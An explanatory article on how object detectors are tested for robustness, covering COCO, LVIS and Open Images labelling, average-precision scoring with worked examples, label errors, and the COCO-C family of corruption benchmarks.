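# Multi-object image datasets for testing the robustness of vision models

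## Testing robustness on images with many objects

Robustness in computer vision is a model's ability to answer correctly when its input changes in ways that should not matter. For example, fog in a street scene does not change which cars are present. To measure robustness, researchers compare a model's scores on ordinary test images with its scores on altered or unusual ones. Much of this work began with ImageNet, a collection of photographs, each with one label from a list of 1,000. Tests on scenes with many objects followed, mostly using images from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a dataset of everyday photographs in which annotators marked and named individual objects. Having more labels per image allows a test to reveal more kinds of failure, but it also makes the score harder to interpret.

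### One label or every object

In image classification, a model gives one label, such as "dog", to the whole picture. In object detection, the model, called a detector, must find every object from a fixed list of categories. It outputs a box, a category and a confidence score for each object it finds. Segmentation marks objects by their pixels instead of by boxes. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a category, so three overlapping dogs form a single region labeled "dog". Instance segmentation outlines each instance separately, in this case each dog.

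A test that scores one right-or-wrong answer per image cannot count partial failures, such as missed objects, invented objects, wrong categories and badly placed boxes. Suppose a photograph shows three dogs in a park, and blur makes a model miss two of them. The label "dog" is still correct, so the score does not change. The score would also stay the same if the model detected a fourth dog in a bush, mistook one of the three for a sheep, or placed a box well to the left of a dog.

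Scoring against a single label can also count correct answers as errors. In 2019 researchers built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure, and models scored 11 to 14 percent lower on it. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues examined 315 models and argue that a substantial part of this drop comes from the scoring rather than from fragility, because more of the new images have several valid labels and a model gets no credit for naming the cup when the official label is the table. The gap shrank considerably when they allowed each model as many answers as the image had valid labels. The relabelling in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found two valid labels on 23.85 percent of ImageNetV2 images and more than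 two on another 24.03 percent. An earlier estimate, which Anzaku and colleagues cite, found two or more on 34.4 percent of a 1,000-image sample, so the figure depends a good deal on who does the labelling.

### Scoring a detector

A detector's box almost never coincides exactly with the one a human annotator drew, so scoring requires a rule for how closely they must match. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a true box is 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. For an object of 40 by 40 pixels, the same 20-pixel error leaves 800 shared pixels out of 2,400, an IoU of 0.33. Under the common threshold of 0.5, only the larger box counts as a match.

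Accuracy is not a useful metric for object detection because calculating it requires a count of true negatives. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) points out that detection has no true negatives. Every image contains an endless number of empty patches that a detector correctly ignores, so they can't be counted. Detectors are instead evaluated by precision, the share of predicted boxes that match an object, and recall, the share of objects that are matched by a box. Average precision (AP) combines the two.

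The calculation is done separately for each category. The usual procedure, which Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) describe in *TIDE*, is to match each true object to at most one detection, pool the detections from all images, sort them by confidence, and recompute precision and recall at each step down the list. In a toy example with one category, dogs, a detector produces five boxes across two photographs. The park photograph shows dogs A, B and C, and the pavement photograph shows dog D.

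| Rank | Confidence | Photograph | Box lies on | IoU | Match at 0.5 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | park | dog A | 0.86 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | park | dog B | 0.81 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | pavement | a dustbin | 0 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | pavement | dog D | 0.72 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
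| 5 | 0.35 | park | dog C, badly placed | 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Precision dips at the dustbin and then recovers. The standard method, which *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) sets out, fills in such dips by replacing each precision with the highest value at that recall or any higher one. AP is the area under the resulting curve. Each dog is worth a step of 0.25 in recall. Precision is 1 over the first two steps, 0.75 over the third and 0 over the fourth, because no box ever matches dog C. So AP = 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) = 0.688. (Software that samples the curve at fixed points gets slightly different answers: 0.691 with COCO's 101 points, 0.682 with the 11 points of the older PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark.)

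This figure is AP50, because a match required an IoU of at least 0.5. COCO's main score, written as AP without a number, averages the result over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and then over categories. In the toy case, the score stays at 0.688 up to a threshold of 0.70. At 0.75 and 0.80, the box on dog D no longer matches and the score falls to 0.5. At 0.85, only the box on dog A matches and the score is 0.25. At 0.90 and 0.95, nothing matches and the score is 0. The average over the ten thresholds is 0.469.

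If the park photograph is blurred until the detector loses dog B and nothing else changes, four boxes remain: dog A, the dustbin, dog D, and the bad box on dog C. Precision is then 1.00, 0.50, 0.67, and 0.50, which gives an AP50 of 0.25 × (1 + 0.67) = 0.417. AP falls to 0.283. Nearly all of the loss in AP50 comes from losing dog B's own recall step. The remaining 0.02 comes from dog D, because with one fewer correct box ranked above it, the dustbin lowers the precision at dog D by more. If the blur had removed dog D instead of dog B, AP50 would have dropped only to 0.5, so how much a missed object lowers AP50 depends on how confident the detector had been about it. A classifier could have answered "dog" for both photographs before and after the blur.

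AP scores can also hide some effects of blur. If blur only lowered the IoU of the three matching boxes in the toy example to 0.62, AP50 would not change, but AP would fall from 0.469 to 0.206. If blur instead halved every confidence score, neither AP50 nor AP would change, because the ranking would stay the same, but a system that shows only boxes with confidence above 0.5 would show none. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), which tests detectors that search drone images for missing people, accounts for such changes by choosing each detector's confidence threshold on clean images and then keeping it fixed, as a rescue team would have to. It also reports AP50, in case the fixed threshold exaggerates a failure.

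### How detectors fail

Two detectors with the same AP can make quite different mistakes. Bolya and colleagues sort these mistakes into six types. A classification error is a box that overlaps an object by at least 0.5 IoU but has the wrong category. A localisation error has the right category but an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5, like the box on dog C. A third type has the wrong category and an IoU in that same range. A duplicate is a second box on an object that already has a better-scoring match. A background error is a box that overlaps no object by more than 0.1, like the one on the dustbin. A missed object is one that the detector failed to find and that no classification or localisation error accounts for.

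To measure how much a type of error matters, they correct it and see how much AP rises. Correcting the box for dog C raises the toy AP50 from 0.688 to 0.900, while deleting the dustbin raises it only to 0.750. They correct each type separately, always starting from the detector's original output, because the order of corrections changes the result. Deleting the dustbin after fixing dog C would raise AP50 by 0.10 instead of 0.06. Older tools made corrections cumulatively, which inflated the apparent importance of whichever error they corrected last.

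When image quality drops, the most common failure of object detectors is missing objects. Borji and Iranmanesh (2019), in *Empirical Upper Bound in Object Detection and More*, applied Gaussian blur to test images and found that missed objects were the most important error, ahead of badly placed boxes. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (2020) similarly reports that missed objects made up about half of the detection error under heavy JPEG compression (quality 10). At lighter compression, badly placed boxes made up a larger share.

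That JPEG study also tested the same compression on several tasks, which is rare. At quality 10, the classifier ResNet-50 fell from 75.3 to 63.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet, the detector Faster R-CNN from 35.4 to 20.4 AP on COCO, and the segmentation model HRNetV2 from 40.6 to 25.0 on an IoU-based score. The classifier kept 84 percent of its clean score, the detector 58 percent and the segmentation model 61 percent. The images, models and metrics all differ, and AP can fall for reasons that don't affect accuracy, so these results can't establish whether detection is more fragile than classification.

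Missed objects are also the hardest failure for a user to notice. In the drone test, none of the three detectors found anyone at the strongest low-light setting, and on 300 real night images, 2 of 759 people were detected. The boxes that the detectors still draw under the various corruptions mostly stay on the person. Vinaykumar and Kamasani observe that an operator can see a misplaced box, but a frame with no boxes looks the same whether the ground is empty or the detector has failed.

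A drop in AP is also a net figure, so it can hide objects that a detector finds only in the corrupted images. Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher (2026), in *Differences in Detection*, compared one detector's results, object by object, on clean COCO images and on copies with moderate Gaussian noise. The detector did much worse on the noisy copies, but it also found some objects in them that it had missed in the clean images. Theodoridis et al. did not expect this and do not explain it.

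### Corruptions, attacks and shifts

A perturbation is any change to the input that should leave the correct answer the same. Corruptions and adversarial attacks are both perturbations, but only adversarial attacks are tailored to the model.

A corruption is an artificial degradation, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that is the same for every model. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus et al., 2019) opens with an example in which Faster R-CNN labels a dragon as a bird and, after snow is added to the picture, fails to detect it at all, although a human viewer still sees the dragon easily.

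An adversarial attack is a change to an image, computed to make a particular model fail. For example, an attacker might adjust the pixels of a street photograph by amounts too small to see until a particular detector no longer detects the pedestrian. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) explain in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that corruption tests estimate a model's average accuracy over a range of degradations, while adversarial tests look for the worst case among all changes below a fixed size.

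In a natural distribution shift, the test images are unedited photographs that show objects in poses, places or weather rarely seen in the model's training images. Photographs taken in snow are an example, whereas snow added by a program is a corruption. Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, drew boxes on images from ObjectNet, a collection of household objects that crowd workers photographed from odd angles against varied backgrounds. EfficientDet, a detector trained on COCO, scored 51.2 AP on COCO and 23.9 on these images. Some of that gap may come from the labelling, which covers only 29 of COCO's 80 categories and gives each image one box. The scenes often contain other objects, so a detector can lose points for correctly finding a second one. The types of error can also differ between datasets. On another set, which mixes images from COCO and OpenImages,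 Borji found that boxes on empty background far outweighed every other type of error, whereas on COCO the main types were about equal.

The corruptions in the detection tests come from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built for testing classifiers. It has 15 corruptions in four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each has five severity levels, from barely noticeable to extreme, which gives 75 degraded versions of the ImageNet validation images. Where possible, they added random variation, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image. They discourage training on the 15 corruptions, since a model fitted to them would look more robust than it is, and supply four others (speckle noise, Gaussian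 blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. They stored the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so the "Gaussian noise" images also have slight compression damage.

Michaelis and colleagues adapted the ImageNet-C code to images of any size and applied it to object detection, and *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) still includes 19 ImageNet-C-style operators in its tests on COCO. Part of the appeal is that the corrupted images don't need new labels. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), for instance, uses the original COCO labels at all five severity levels. Reusing labels is safe for noise or fog, but elastic distortion moves pixels, so it can shift a dog's outline relative to its box even though the label "dog" stays correct. Vinaykumar and Kamasani limited the ripple in their simulated floodwater to about 1.4 pixels,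 far smaller than a person in the frame.

In the detection literature, mean performance under corruption (mPC) measures how well a model performs on the changed images, relative performance under corruption (rPC) measures the share of its clean performance it keeps, and effective robustness measures whether it does better than its clean score predicts. The choice of measure matters because a model can improve on one but not on another. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50 made on average only 76.7 percent as many errors on corrupted images as AlexNet, an older classifier. But when they measured the drop from each model's clean accuracy, ResNet-50 did slightly worse, scoring 105 to AlexNet's 100. Its advantage on corrupted images came mostly from being more accurate on images in general.

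## COCO: collecting and labelling everyday scenes

In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) set out to collect pictures of ordinary scenes and separately outline every object from a fixed list of categories. Corruption tests reuse these labels, so a detector's score on a photograph with added fog depends partly on which objects people marked in the clear original, and how carefully.

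### Finding photographs with several objects

An iconic image is a photograph with one large, centred object in a typical view, such as a bicycle in profile with nothing in front of it. A web search for a single category returns mostly iconic images. Lin and colleagues believed that the recognition systems of the time worked well on these images but did poorly on objects that were in the background, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. They therefore wanted a dataset of mostly non-iconic images.

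The COCO team chose the categories first. Candidates came from PASCAL VOC, from lists of common words for visible things, and from children aged 4 to 8, who named every object they saw indoors and outdoors. The team then rated the 272 candidates by how common, useful and varied they were, and settled on 91. The list includes only countable objects, such as dogs and chairs, and leaves out things like sky and grass. It uses everyday names, such as "dog" rather than "mammal" or "German shepherd".

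The photographs came from Flickr, a site where amateurs upload pictures with keywords. Searching for "dog" mostly brought up iconic images, in which the dog is large and centred. Searching for pairs, such as "dog + car", brought up many more non-iconic images, and to the team's surprise these usually showed several other categories as well. The team also searched for objects paired with 40 types of scene, and took no more than five photographs that one person had shot within a short time. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, then went through the candidates in grids of 128 and removed the iconic ones. For the few categories that rarely appear with others, the team searched for the single word and relied on this filtering. The final collection contained 328,000 images.

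Because of the pair searches, the combinations of objects in COCO depend on the search terms as well as on which objects appear together in everyday scenes. The dataset therefore may not reliably show how often, for example, dogs appear near cars.

### Labelling by crowd workers

In the first stage, category labelling, Lin and colleagues grouped the 91 categories into 11 super-categories, such as animals, vehicles and furniture, because asking workers a yes-or-no question about every category in every image would have cost too much. A worker who saw no animals could skip cats, dogs and sheep in one step. If there were animals, the worker dragged an icon for each animal category onto one example of it. Eight workers labelled each image, and a category advanced to the next stage if any of them marked it, since later stages could remove mistakes. This stage took about 20,000 hours of work.

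Lin and colleagues used eight workers so that a category would rarely be missed. If each worker has at least an even chance of marking a category that is clearly present, the chance that all eight miss it is at most 0.5^8, or about 0.004. They also examined how recall rose with more workers, and estimated that eight find over 99 percent of the categories present.

The 0.004 figure holds only if each worker is more likely than not to notice the object and workers miss things independently of one another. For a distant bottle that one worker in five would spot, the chance that all eight miss it is 0.8^8, or about 0.17. The chance is higher if workers tend to overlook the same objects, which seems likely for small or half-hidden ones.

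In the second stage, instance spotting, eight workers per image placed a cross on every instance of a category found in the first stage, up to ten instances per worker. They saw the instance from the first stage as a starting point and could use a magnifying tool for small objects. This stage took about 10,000 hours.

Segmentation came next and was by far the slowest stage. For each object, one worker traced the outline as a polygon. This took more than 22 hours per 1,000 objects, or about 55,000 hours for the 2.5 million objects planned. The first outlines were coarse, so Lin and colleagues added a training task for each category that required workers to trace a sample object until their outline matched a reference closely enough. Only about one in three workers passed.

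Because a single person had drawn each outline, other workers verified it. They saw 64 outlines at a time and picked out the bad ones. Four of the 64 were known to be bad, and a worker had to catch at least three of them to complete the task. Three workers judged each outline at first. If any of them objected, two more judged it, and it was kept only if four of the five approved. Otherwise the object went back into the queue for someone else to trace.

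When an image contained many instances of one category, such as bananas on a truck, workers outlined 10 to 15 of them individually and painted over the rest as a single crowd region.

### Contents and splits

COCO images have an average of 7.7 labelled instances from 3.5 categories. ImageNet's detection images average 3.0 instances and PASCAL VOC's average 2.3, and both average fewer than two categories per image. Only about 10 percent of COCO images show a single category, compared with more than 60 percent in the other two datasets. COCO's objects are also smaller on average.

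The public release covers 80 of the 91 categories. Lin and colleagues left out hats, shoes and eyeglasses because there were too many of them, and blenders and hair brushes because there were too few. They also left out mirrors, windows, doors and street signs, which were too ambiguous to label well, and plates and desks, which workers confused with bowls and dining tables.

The 2014 release had 82,783 training images, 40,504 validation images and 40,775 test images. Lin and colleagues removed near-duplicates across these splits and grouped images by photographer and date, so that test scenes would not also appear in the training set. The 2017 version re-divides the same 123,287 training and validation images into about 118,000 for training and 5,000 for validation. The organisers keep the test labels private, so researchers who want to alter images and score the results themselves need the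 5,000 validation images, known as val2017.

An early experiment by Lin and colleagues showed that detecting objects was harder in COCO than in PASCAL VOC. They trained the Deformable Parts Model, a detector from before the deep-learning era, on PASCAL VOC and tested it on the 20 categories that the two datasets share. Its overall AP fell from 29.6 on PASCAL VOC to 16.9 on COCO. The drop was small for buses (50.5 to 45.4) but much larger for bicycles (49.0 to 17.9) and cars (43.1 to 18.3).

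Part of that drop could come from testing the detector on a dataset it was not trained on, but a version trained on COCO also scored lower on COCO (19.1) than on PASCAL VOC (26.8). Lin and colleagues attributed this gap to COCO's objects often being partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. The COCO-trained version also did slightly worse on PASCAL VOC than the version trained on PASCAL VOC, and they suggested that difficult examples can act as noise for a model too simple to learn from them.

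### What counts as an error

COCO's scoring treats the labels as complete for the 80 categories, so a predicted "apple" box that matches no labelled apple counts as a false positive, like the box on the dustbin in the earlier example.

Crowd regions are the exception, because detections inside them count neither for nor against the detector. If fog hides the back rows of a stadium crowd, the score stays the same, although the 10 to 15 spectators with their own outlines still count towards it.

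Objects outside COCO's category list affect a detector's score only when the detector labels them as something on the list. For example, a detector isn't penalized for missing a window, but it makes an error if frost on the image causes it to label the window a television.

A detector can lose points for finding an object in a listed category that the annotators overlooked. Suppose a photograph shows four apples, but only three are labelled. A detector finds all four, with a confidence of 0.95 for one labelled apple, 0.90 for the unlabelled one, and 0.80 and 0.60 for the other two. The second box is correct, but it counts as a false positive. In order of confidence, precision after each box is 1.00, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.75. Each labelled apple accounts for a third of the recall, so after filling in the dips as before, AP50 is (1 + 0.75 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.833. With complete labels, it would have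 been 1.

If blur makes the detector miss only the unlabelled apple, the three remaining boxes all match and the score rises to 1. With complete labels, the score would have fallen to 0.75 because the detector missed one of the four apples.

| AP50 for apples | Clear photograph | Blurred photograph | Share of clean score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of four apples labelled | 0.833 | 1.000 | 120% |
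| All four apples labelled | 1.000 | 0.750 | 75% |

The detector's score rose even though the detector got worse. AP50 would also be 1 if the detector still found the apple but blur lowered its confidence in that detection below 0.60, because the false positive would then rank last, where it does not lower AP50.

Real tests pool thousands of images, so the distortion is much smaller than in this example. Its size depends on how often detectors assign high confidence to objects that annotators missed. Many of those objects are small, and a detector probably ranks most of them low, which limits the distortion. Still, missing labels tend to make a detector look more robust than it is. They lower its measured accuracy when it correctly finds unlabelled objects, and corruption can reverse some of that loss by making it miss them.

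### Two other ways to label a crowded scene

LVIS (Large Vocabulary Instance Segmentation) and Open Images have far more categories than COCO, so annotators could not check every image for every category. The datasets' creators had to decide how to score a predicted box when no annotator had looked for its category in that image.

Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019), in *LVIS*, labelled COCO's images with more than 1,000 categories. At that scale the categories overlap. If an annotator labelled a toy deer only as "toy", a detector that correctly labelled it "deer" would be marked wrong. They therefore treated the dataset as a collection of small datasets, one for each category. Each category has a positive set of images, in which annotators outlined every instance they could, and a negative set, in which they confirmed that there were none. Detectors are scored on a category only in those two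 sets, so a box labelled "apple" on any other image has no effect, whether it is right or wrong. Detectors are not told which images belong to which set, so they still have to look for every category in every image.

To build the positive sets, annotators took turns marking an object of a category that nobody had yet named in the image, until three had given up. A name counted only if it came up in two separate rounds. Other annotators then marked and outlined every further instance, and up to five people checked whether any remained. If two of them thought so, the image was flagged for that category, which happened in 9 percent of cases. On a flagged image, extra boxes of the category do not count as false positives, but the detector must still find the labelled instances. In the example of the four apples, a flag would have removed the penalty for the second box, and the clear photograph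 would have scored 1.

LVIS does not count some false detections, which is a real drawback for a robustness test. If fog caused a detector to report a boat in an image that LVIS annotators had not checked for boats, the error would count under COCO but not under LVIS.

In *The Open Images Dataset V4*, Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018) collected about 9 million Flickr photographs without using a list of search words, to keep the mix of objects natural. They removed pictures that appeared elsewhere on the web, because many of those are simple. An image classifier proposed labels for each whole image, and people confirmed or rejected them. Annotators then drew boxes around every instance of each confirmed class, for 600 classes on 1.9 million images. The scoring counts a detection as an error if people had rejected that class in that image, and ignores it if nobody had checked the class.

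In Open Images, experts found boxes around 98.2 percent of the instances of classes that people had confirmed. The class labels were much less complete. When two experts examined 100 images, the verified labels covered only 43 percent of the classes present, or 59 percent when objects that were tiny, badly hidden or cut off were excluded. Kuznetsova and colleagues compare this with 83 percent for COCO. They attribute that figure to Lin and colleagues, whose paper estimates over 99 percent, and do not explain the difference.

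In the Open Images validation and test sets, people checked a label only if a classifier was more than 50 percent confident in it, so objects that the classifier could barely recognise often have no label. These are probably the same objects that a little blur or noise would hide from a detector, so a corruption test on Open Images could miss some of the damage. COCO's workers also overlooked small objects, but they looked for objects themselves instead of checking labels suggested by a model.

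COCO and Open Images also treat dense groups differently. Open Images uses a single box for more than five heavily overlapping instances, and its main metric requires at least one detection inside that box. A detector that misses the whole group is penalised once, whereas missing a COCO crowd region carries no penalty. Group boxes make up about 6 percent of the Open Images training labels, and crowd regions about 1.2 percent of COCO's.

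### Errors in COCO's labels

Several groups have re-examined COCO's images. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, inspected thousands of outlines and found recurring faults. Polygons follow curved edges only roughly. The drawing tool could not cut holes, so the outline of a pair of scissors includes the space inside the handles. Where one object stands in front of another, some annotators traced around the nearer object and others traced straight across it. Some apples and donuts have no label, and some bunches of bananas are labelled as one banana. The val2017 set also contained 410 pairs of outlines that nearly coincided, often because one object had two labels, such as an armchair marked as both a chair and a couch.

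*Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) used an automatic check to flag 25,144 COCO annotations, 2.8 percent of the total, for human review. The flagged annotations included groups enclosed in a single box, misplaced boxes, and pictures of people within a scene that were labelled "person" as if they were actual people. Whether labels of this last kind are errors depends on what the detector is meant to do.

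The most thorough recount of the objects in val2017 comes from *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026). Annotators marked every possible object with a point in three rounds, seeing the points from earlier rounds and adding any that were missing. Two annotators then worked on the box for each point, and at least 11 voted on its category. The number of labelled objects rose 40 percent, from 36,781 to 51,487. Experts who examined 600 of the images found that the original labels missed 13.1 percent of the visible objects and the new labels missed 6.1 percent.

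These figures are hard to reconcile. If the original labels missed 13.1 percent, the true total would be about 42,300, well below the new count. Part of the increase is probably because the new annotators also labelled the individuals in groups that COCO had covered with one annotation.

Penquitt and colleagues compared the two sets of labels object by object and counted 16,219 missing boxes in COCO, 7,736 badly placed ones and only 254 with the wrong category. Most of the missing objects were small or hard to name. Among objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and whose category the annotators largely agreed on, badly placed boxes were more common than missing ones (3,497 versus 2,685).

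Researchers don't agree on when the labels are complete. Singh and colleagues also set out to label every instance in val2017, and counted 40,689. In *Benchmarking a Benchmark*, Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues (2023) told their annotators to ignore anything smaller than 10 by 10 pixels.

### How corrected labels change the scores

Replacing COCO's labels with those of LVIS changes the average box score surprisingly little. Gupta and colleagues scored a standard detector trained on COCO, Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, against both sets of labels for the COCO categories. It had 38.2 AP with COCO's labels and 38.8 with those of LVIS. Two larger models also changed by less than one point. These small differences are reassuring, but the two scoring rules also differ, so effects in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

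Zimmermann and colleagues relabelled all 123,287 training and validation images to make Sama-COCO, with up to 500 annotators working at a time. The annotators saw the existing labels and could keep, change or delete them. They were told to trace objects tightly and to separate crowds into individuals as far as possible. The researchers then trained a Faster R-CNN detector on each set of labels and tested each detector on both sets.

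| Box AP | Tested on COCO labels | Tested on Sama-COCO labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on COCO labels | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| Trained on Sama-COCO labels | 38.4 | 40.9 |

On each test, the detector trained on the same style of labels scored almost two points higher. The authors themselves say that neither set is simply better. A detector learns its annotators' habits as well as the appearance of the objects, and both raise its score. A gap of one or two points between two detectors may therefore mean little if they trained on different labels.

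Cleaner training labels seem to help a bit. *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025) reports that training on automatically corrected COCO labels raised Faster R-CNN from 34.3 to 35.4 AP on Sama-COCO's validation labels.

Scores for outlines change far more than scores for boxes. Singh and colleagues made COCO-ReM (COCO with Refined Masks) by redrawing the outlines with the general-purpose Segment Anything Model, then adding missing objects from LVIS and from detectors trained on it, and finally removing duplicates. They checked every redrawn validation outline by eye and corrected about 900. All fifty detectors they tested had been trained on the old labels, yet scored higher on the new ones.

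Almost all of the gain came from the outlines. Averaged over four strong models, mask AP (average precision with outlines in place of boxes) rose from 49.6 to 57.3 after the first step, then fell to 55.6 when Singh and colleagues added the LVIS objects. They attribute the drop to the larger number of objects in the test, but the added objects may also be harder to find. The gain appears only when scoring requires a close fit. At an IoU threshold of 0.5 the scores barely changed, and for one ResNet-50 model AP50 fell from 58.5 to 56.8 while overall AP rose from 37.1 to 39.1.

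The ranking of the detectors changed too. On the old labels, Cascade ViTDet-L scored slightly higher than Mask2Former with a Swin-L backbone, by 50.0 to 49.7. On COCO-ReM, Mask2Former led by 56.4 to 55.4. Mask2Former draws visibly sharper outlines, which had lowered its score against the coarse polygons in the old labels. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern across many pairs of models. However, a model drew most of the new outlines, so detectors that draw similar outlines might score higher than their accuracy warrants.

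Penquitt and colleagues, by contrast, found that rankings stayed largely stable on their labels, despite adding far more objects. The two results are compatible because Penquitt and colleagues scored boxes, while Singh and colleagues scored outlines, where the old labels were weakest. This suggests that, for robustness tests that report box AP, COCO's labels are good enough to rank two detectors on clear images. It is less certain that they correctly measure how much AP either detector loses under corruption, because missing labels can affect clear and corrupted images differently, as with the four apples.

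Label errors also limit how high any score can go. Zimmermann and colleagues scored each of two sets of human labels against the other, as if a detector had produced it. COCO's boxes scored 47.0 AP with Sama-COCO's as the ground truth, and Sama-COCO's scored 48.3 AP with COCO's as the ground truth. Some detectors score higher on COCO, which Zimmermann and colleagues take as a sign that these detectors have fitted the dataset's particular style. But the comparison is unfair to the human labels, because AP ranks predictions by confidence and human labels have no confidence scores.

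Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024), in *Label Convergence*, dealt with this by modifying AP to compare two sets of labels directly. LVIS suited the purpose because Gupta and colleagues had put 5,000 images through most of the labelling process twice, with the same instructions. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst used the disagreements between the two rounds to estimate that no detector can score more than about 63 to 68 AP on LVIS. The best model they tested was already at the upper end of that range. They could not work out a limit for COCO because their only second set of labels for it covered just five categories, and its annotators had followed different guidelines, so a disagreement might come from a difference in the rules rather than an error.

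## Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C: artificial corruptions

In 2019 Michaelis and colleagues built three robustness tests by using a program to corrupt images from existing datasets while keeping the original labels. Pascal-C uses the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images, COCO-C uses COCO's val2017 images, and Cityscapes-C uses the validation images of Cityscapes, which show street scenes photographed from a car in clear conditions. Each image is corrupted in 15 ways at five severity levels, so COCO-C alone contains 375,000 images.

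### The 15 corruptions

All 15 corruptions come from ImageNet-C. Michaelis and colleagues adapted the code to handle images of any size and the greyscale photographs that make up 2 to 3 percent of PASCAL VOC and COCO. They also replaced the outside software that had produced motion blur and part of the snow effect. The corruptions are partly random, and *Corruption Benchmarking*, the guide to the test in the widely used detection library MMDetection, notes that scores vary slightly from run to run.

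The table shows COCO-C scores from *VLOD-TTA* (2025) for YOLO-World, a detector that takes its list of categories as text.

| Group | Corruption | Effect on the image | AP at severity 1 | AP at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | random change to every pixel | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Noise | Shot noise | grain, as in a photograph taken in dim light | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| Noise | Impulse noise | scattered pixels take extreme values | 25.2 | 0.1 |
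| Blur | Defocus blur | lens out of focus | 32.6 | 8.8 |
| Blur | Frosted glass blur | view through a frosted pane | 28.8 | 2.8 |
| Blur | Motion blur | camera moves sideways | 30.2 | 5.2 |
| Blur | Zoom blur | camera moves towards the scene | 13.4 | 3.7 |
| Weather | Snow | falling flakes | 27.3 | 15.4 |
| Weather | Frost | ice crystals over the picture | 32.2 | 20.0 |
| Weather | Fog | pale haze | 34.8 | 31.4 |
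| Weather | Brightness | everything lighter | 36.7 | 31.8 |
| Digital | Contrast | light and dark move closer together | 34.9 | 5.4 |
| Digital | Elastic distortion | small regions stretch or shift | 32.2 | 15.0 |
| Digital | Pixelation | coarse blocks | 24.8 | 2.8 |
| Digital | JPEG compression | compression damage | 26.8 | 4.2 |

The weakest zoom blur harms this detector far more than the strongest fog, so the same severity level does not mean the same damage for every corruption. At severity 1, the detector's AP is 55 percent of its AP50 under zoom blur, compared with 70 percent under Gaussian noise, so the boxes it places fit less closely under zoom blur. Zoom blur smears an object outwards, while the label still marks where the edges were in the sharp photograph. Part of the loss may therefore come from the labels, as with elastic distortion.

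Fog and brightness change almost every pixel, yet they do the least harm. To see how well the size of a change predicts the damage, Michaelis and colleagues computed the root mean square error (RMSE) of each corruption on PASCAL VOC. The RMSE is the square root of the average squared change in pixel value. Brightening every pixel by 50 on a scale of 0 to 255 gives an RMSE of 50, while turning 3 percent of the pixels black or white, a change of roughly 128 each, gives only 22. Faster R-CNN tended to keep slightly more of its score under corruptions with a larger RMSE (a correlation of 0.45). They explain that fog and brightness alter the image globally and leave its local structure alone, whereas impulse noise alters only a few pixels but has a drastic effect on the detector.

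They also tried structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images look to a person. Its correlation with retained performance was slightly stronger, at 0.48, and in the expected direction, with the detector keeping more of its score when the corrupted image looked more like the original. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that SSIM captures the effect of the corruptions better. But if each of the 15 corruptions counts as one data point, neither correlation is statistically significant by conventional standards.

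### Why detectors may not train on the test corruptions

Michaelis and colleagues kept the ImageNet-C rule against training on the 15 test corruptions. They reasoned that no one can foresee every condition a car will meet, so the test should measure how well a detector handles corruptions it has not seen. Training on a test corruption would defeat this purpose, because what a model learns from one type of distortion carries over poorly to others.

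The benchmark also keeps the four separate ImageNet-C corruptions for tuning. Two of these closely resemble test corruptions (speckle noise resembles the other noises, and Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur), so tuning on them probably gives some advantage on the test.

In practice, the limits of the rule are unclear. *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with detectors trained with random changes in brightness and contrast, which are both among the 15 corruptions. Such changes are a common way to add variety to a training set and were not intended as training for the test, but Gao and colleagues think they helped those detectors adapt to the corrupted images.

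### Computing mPC and rPC

Let P(c, s) be a detector's score on images with corruption c at severity s. The score P is AP50 on Pascal-C and AP on the other two datasets, following the custom for each. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages over the five severity levels and then over the 15 corruptions:

mPC = (1/15) Σ_c [ (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s) ]

Relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides the result by the score on the undamaged images:

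rPC = mPC / P(clean)

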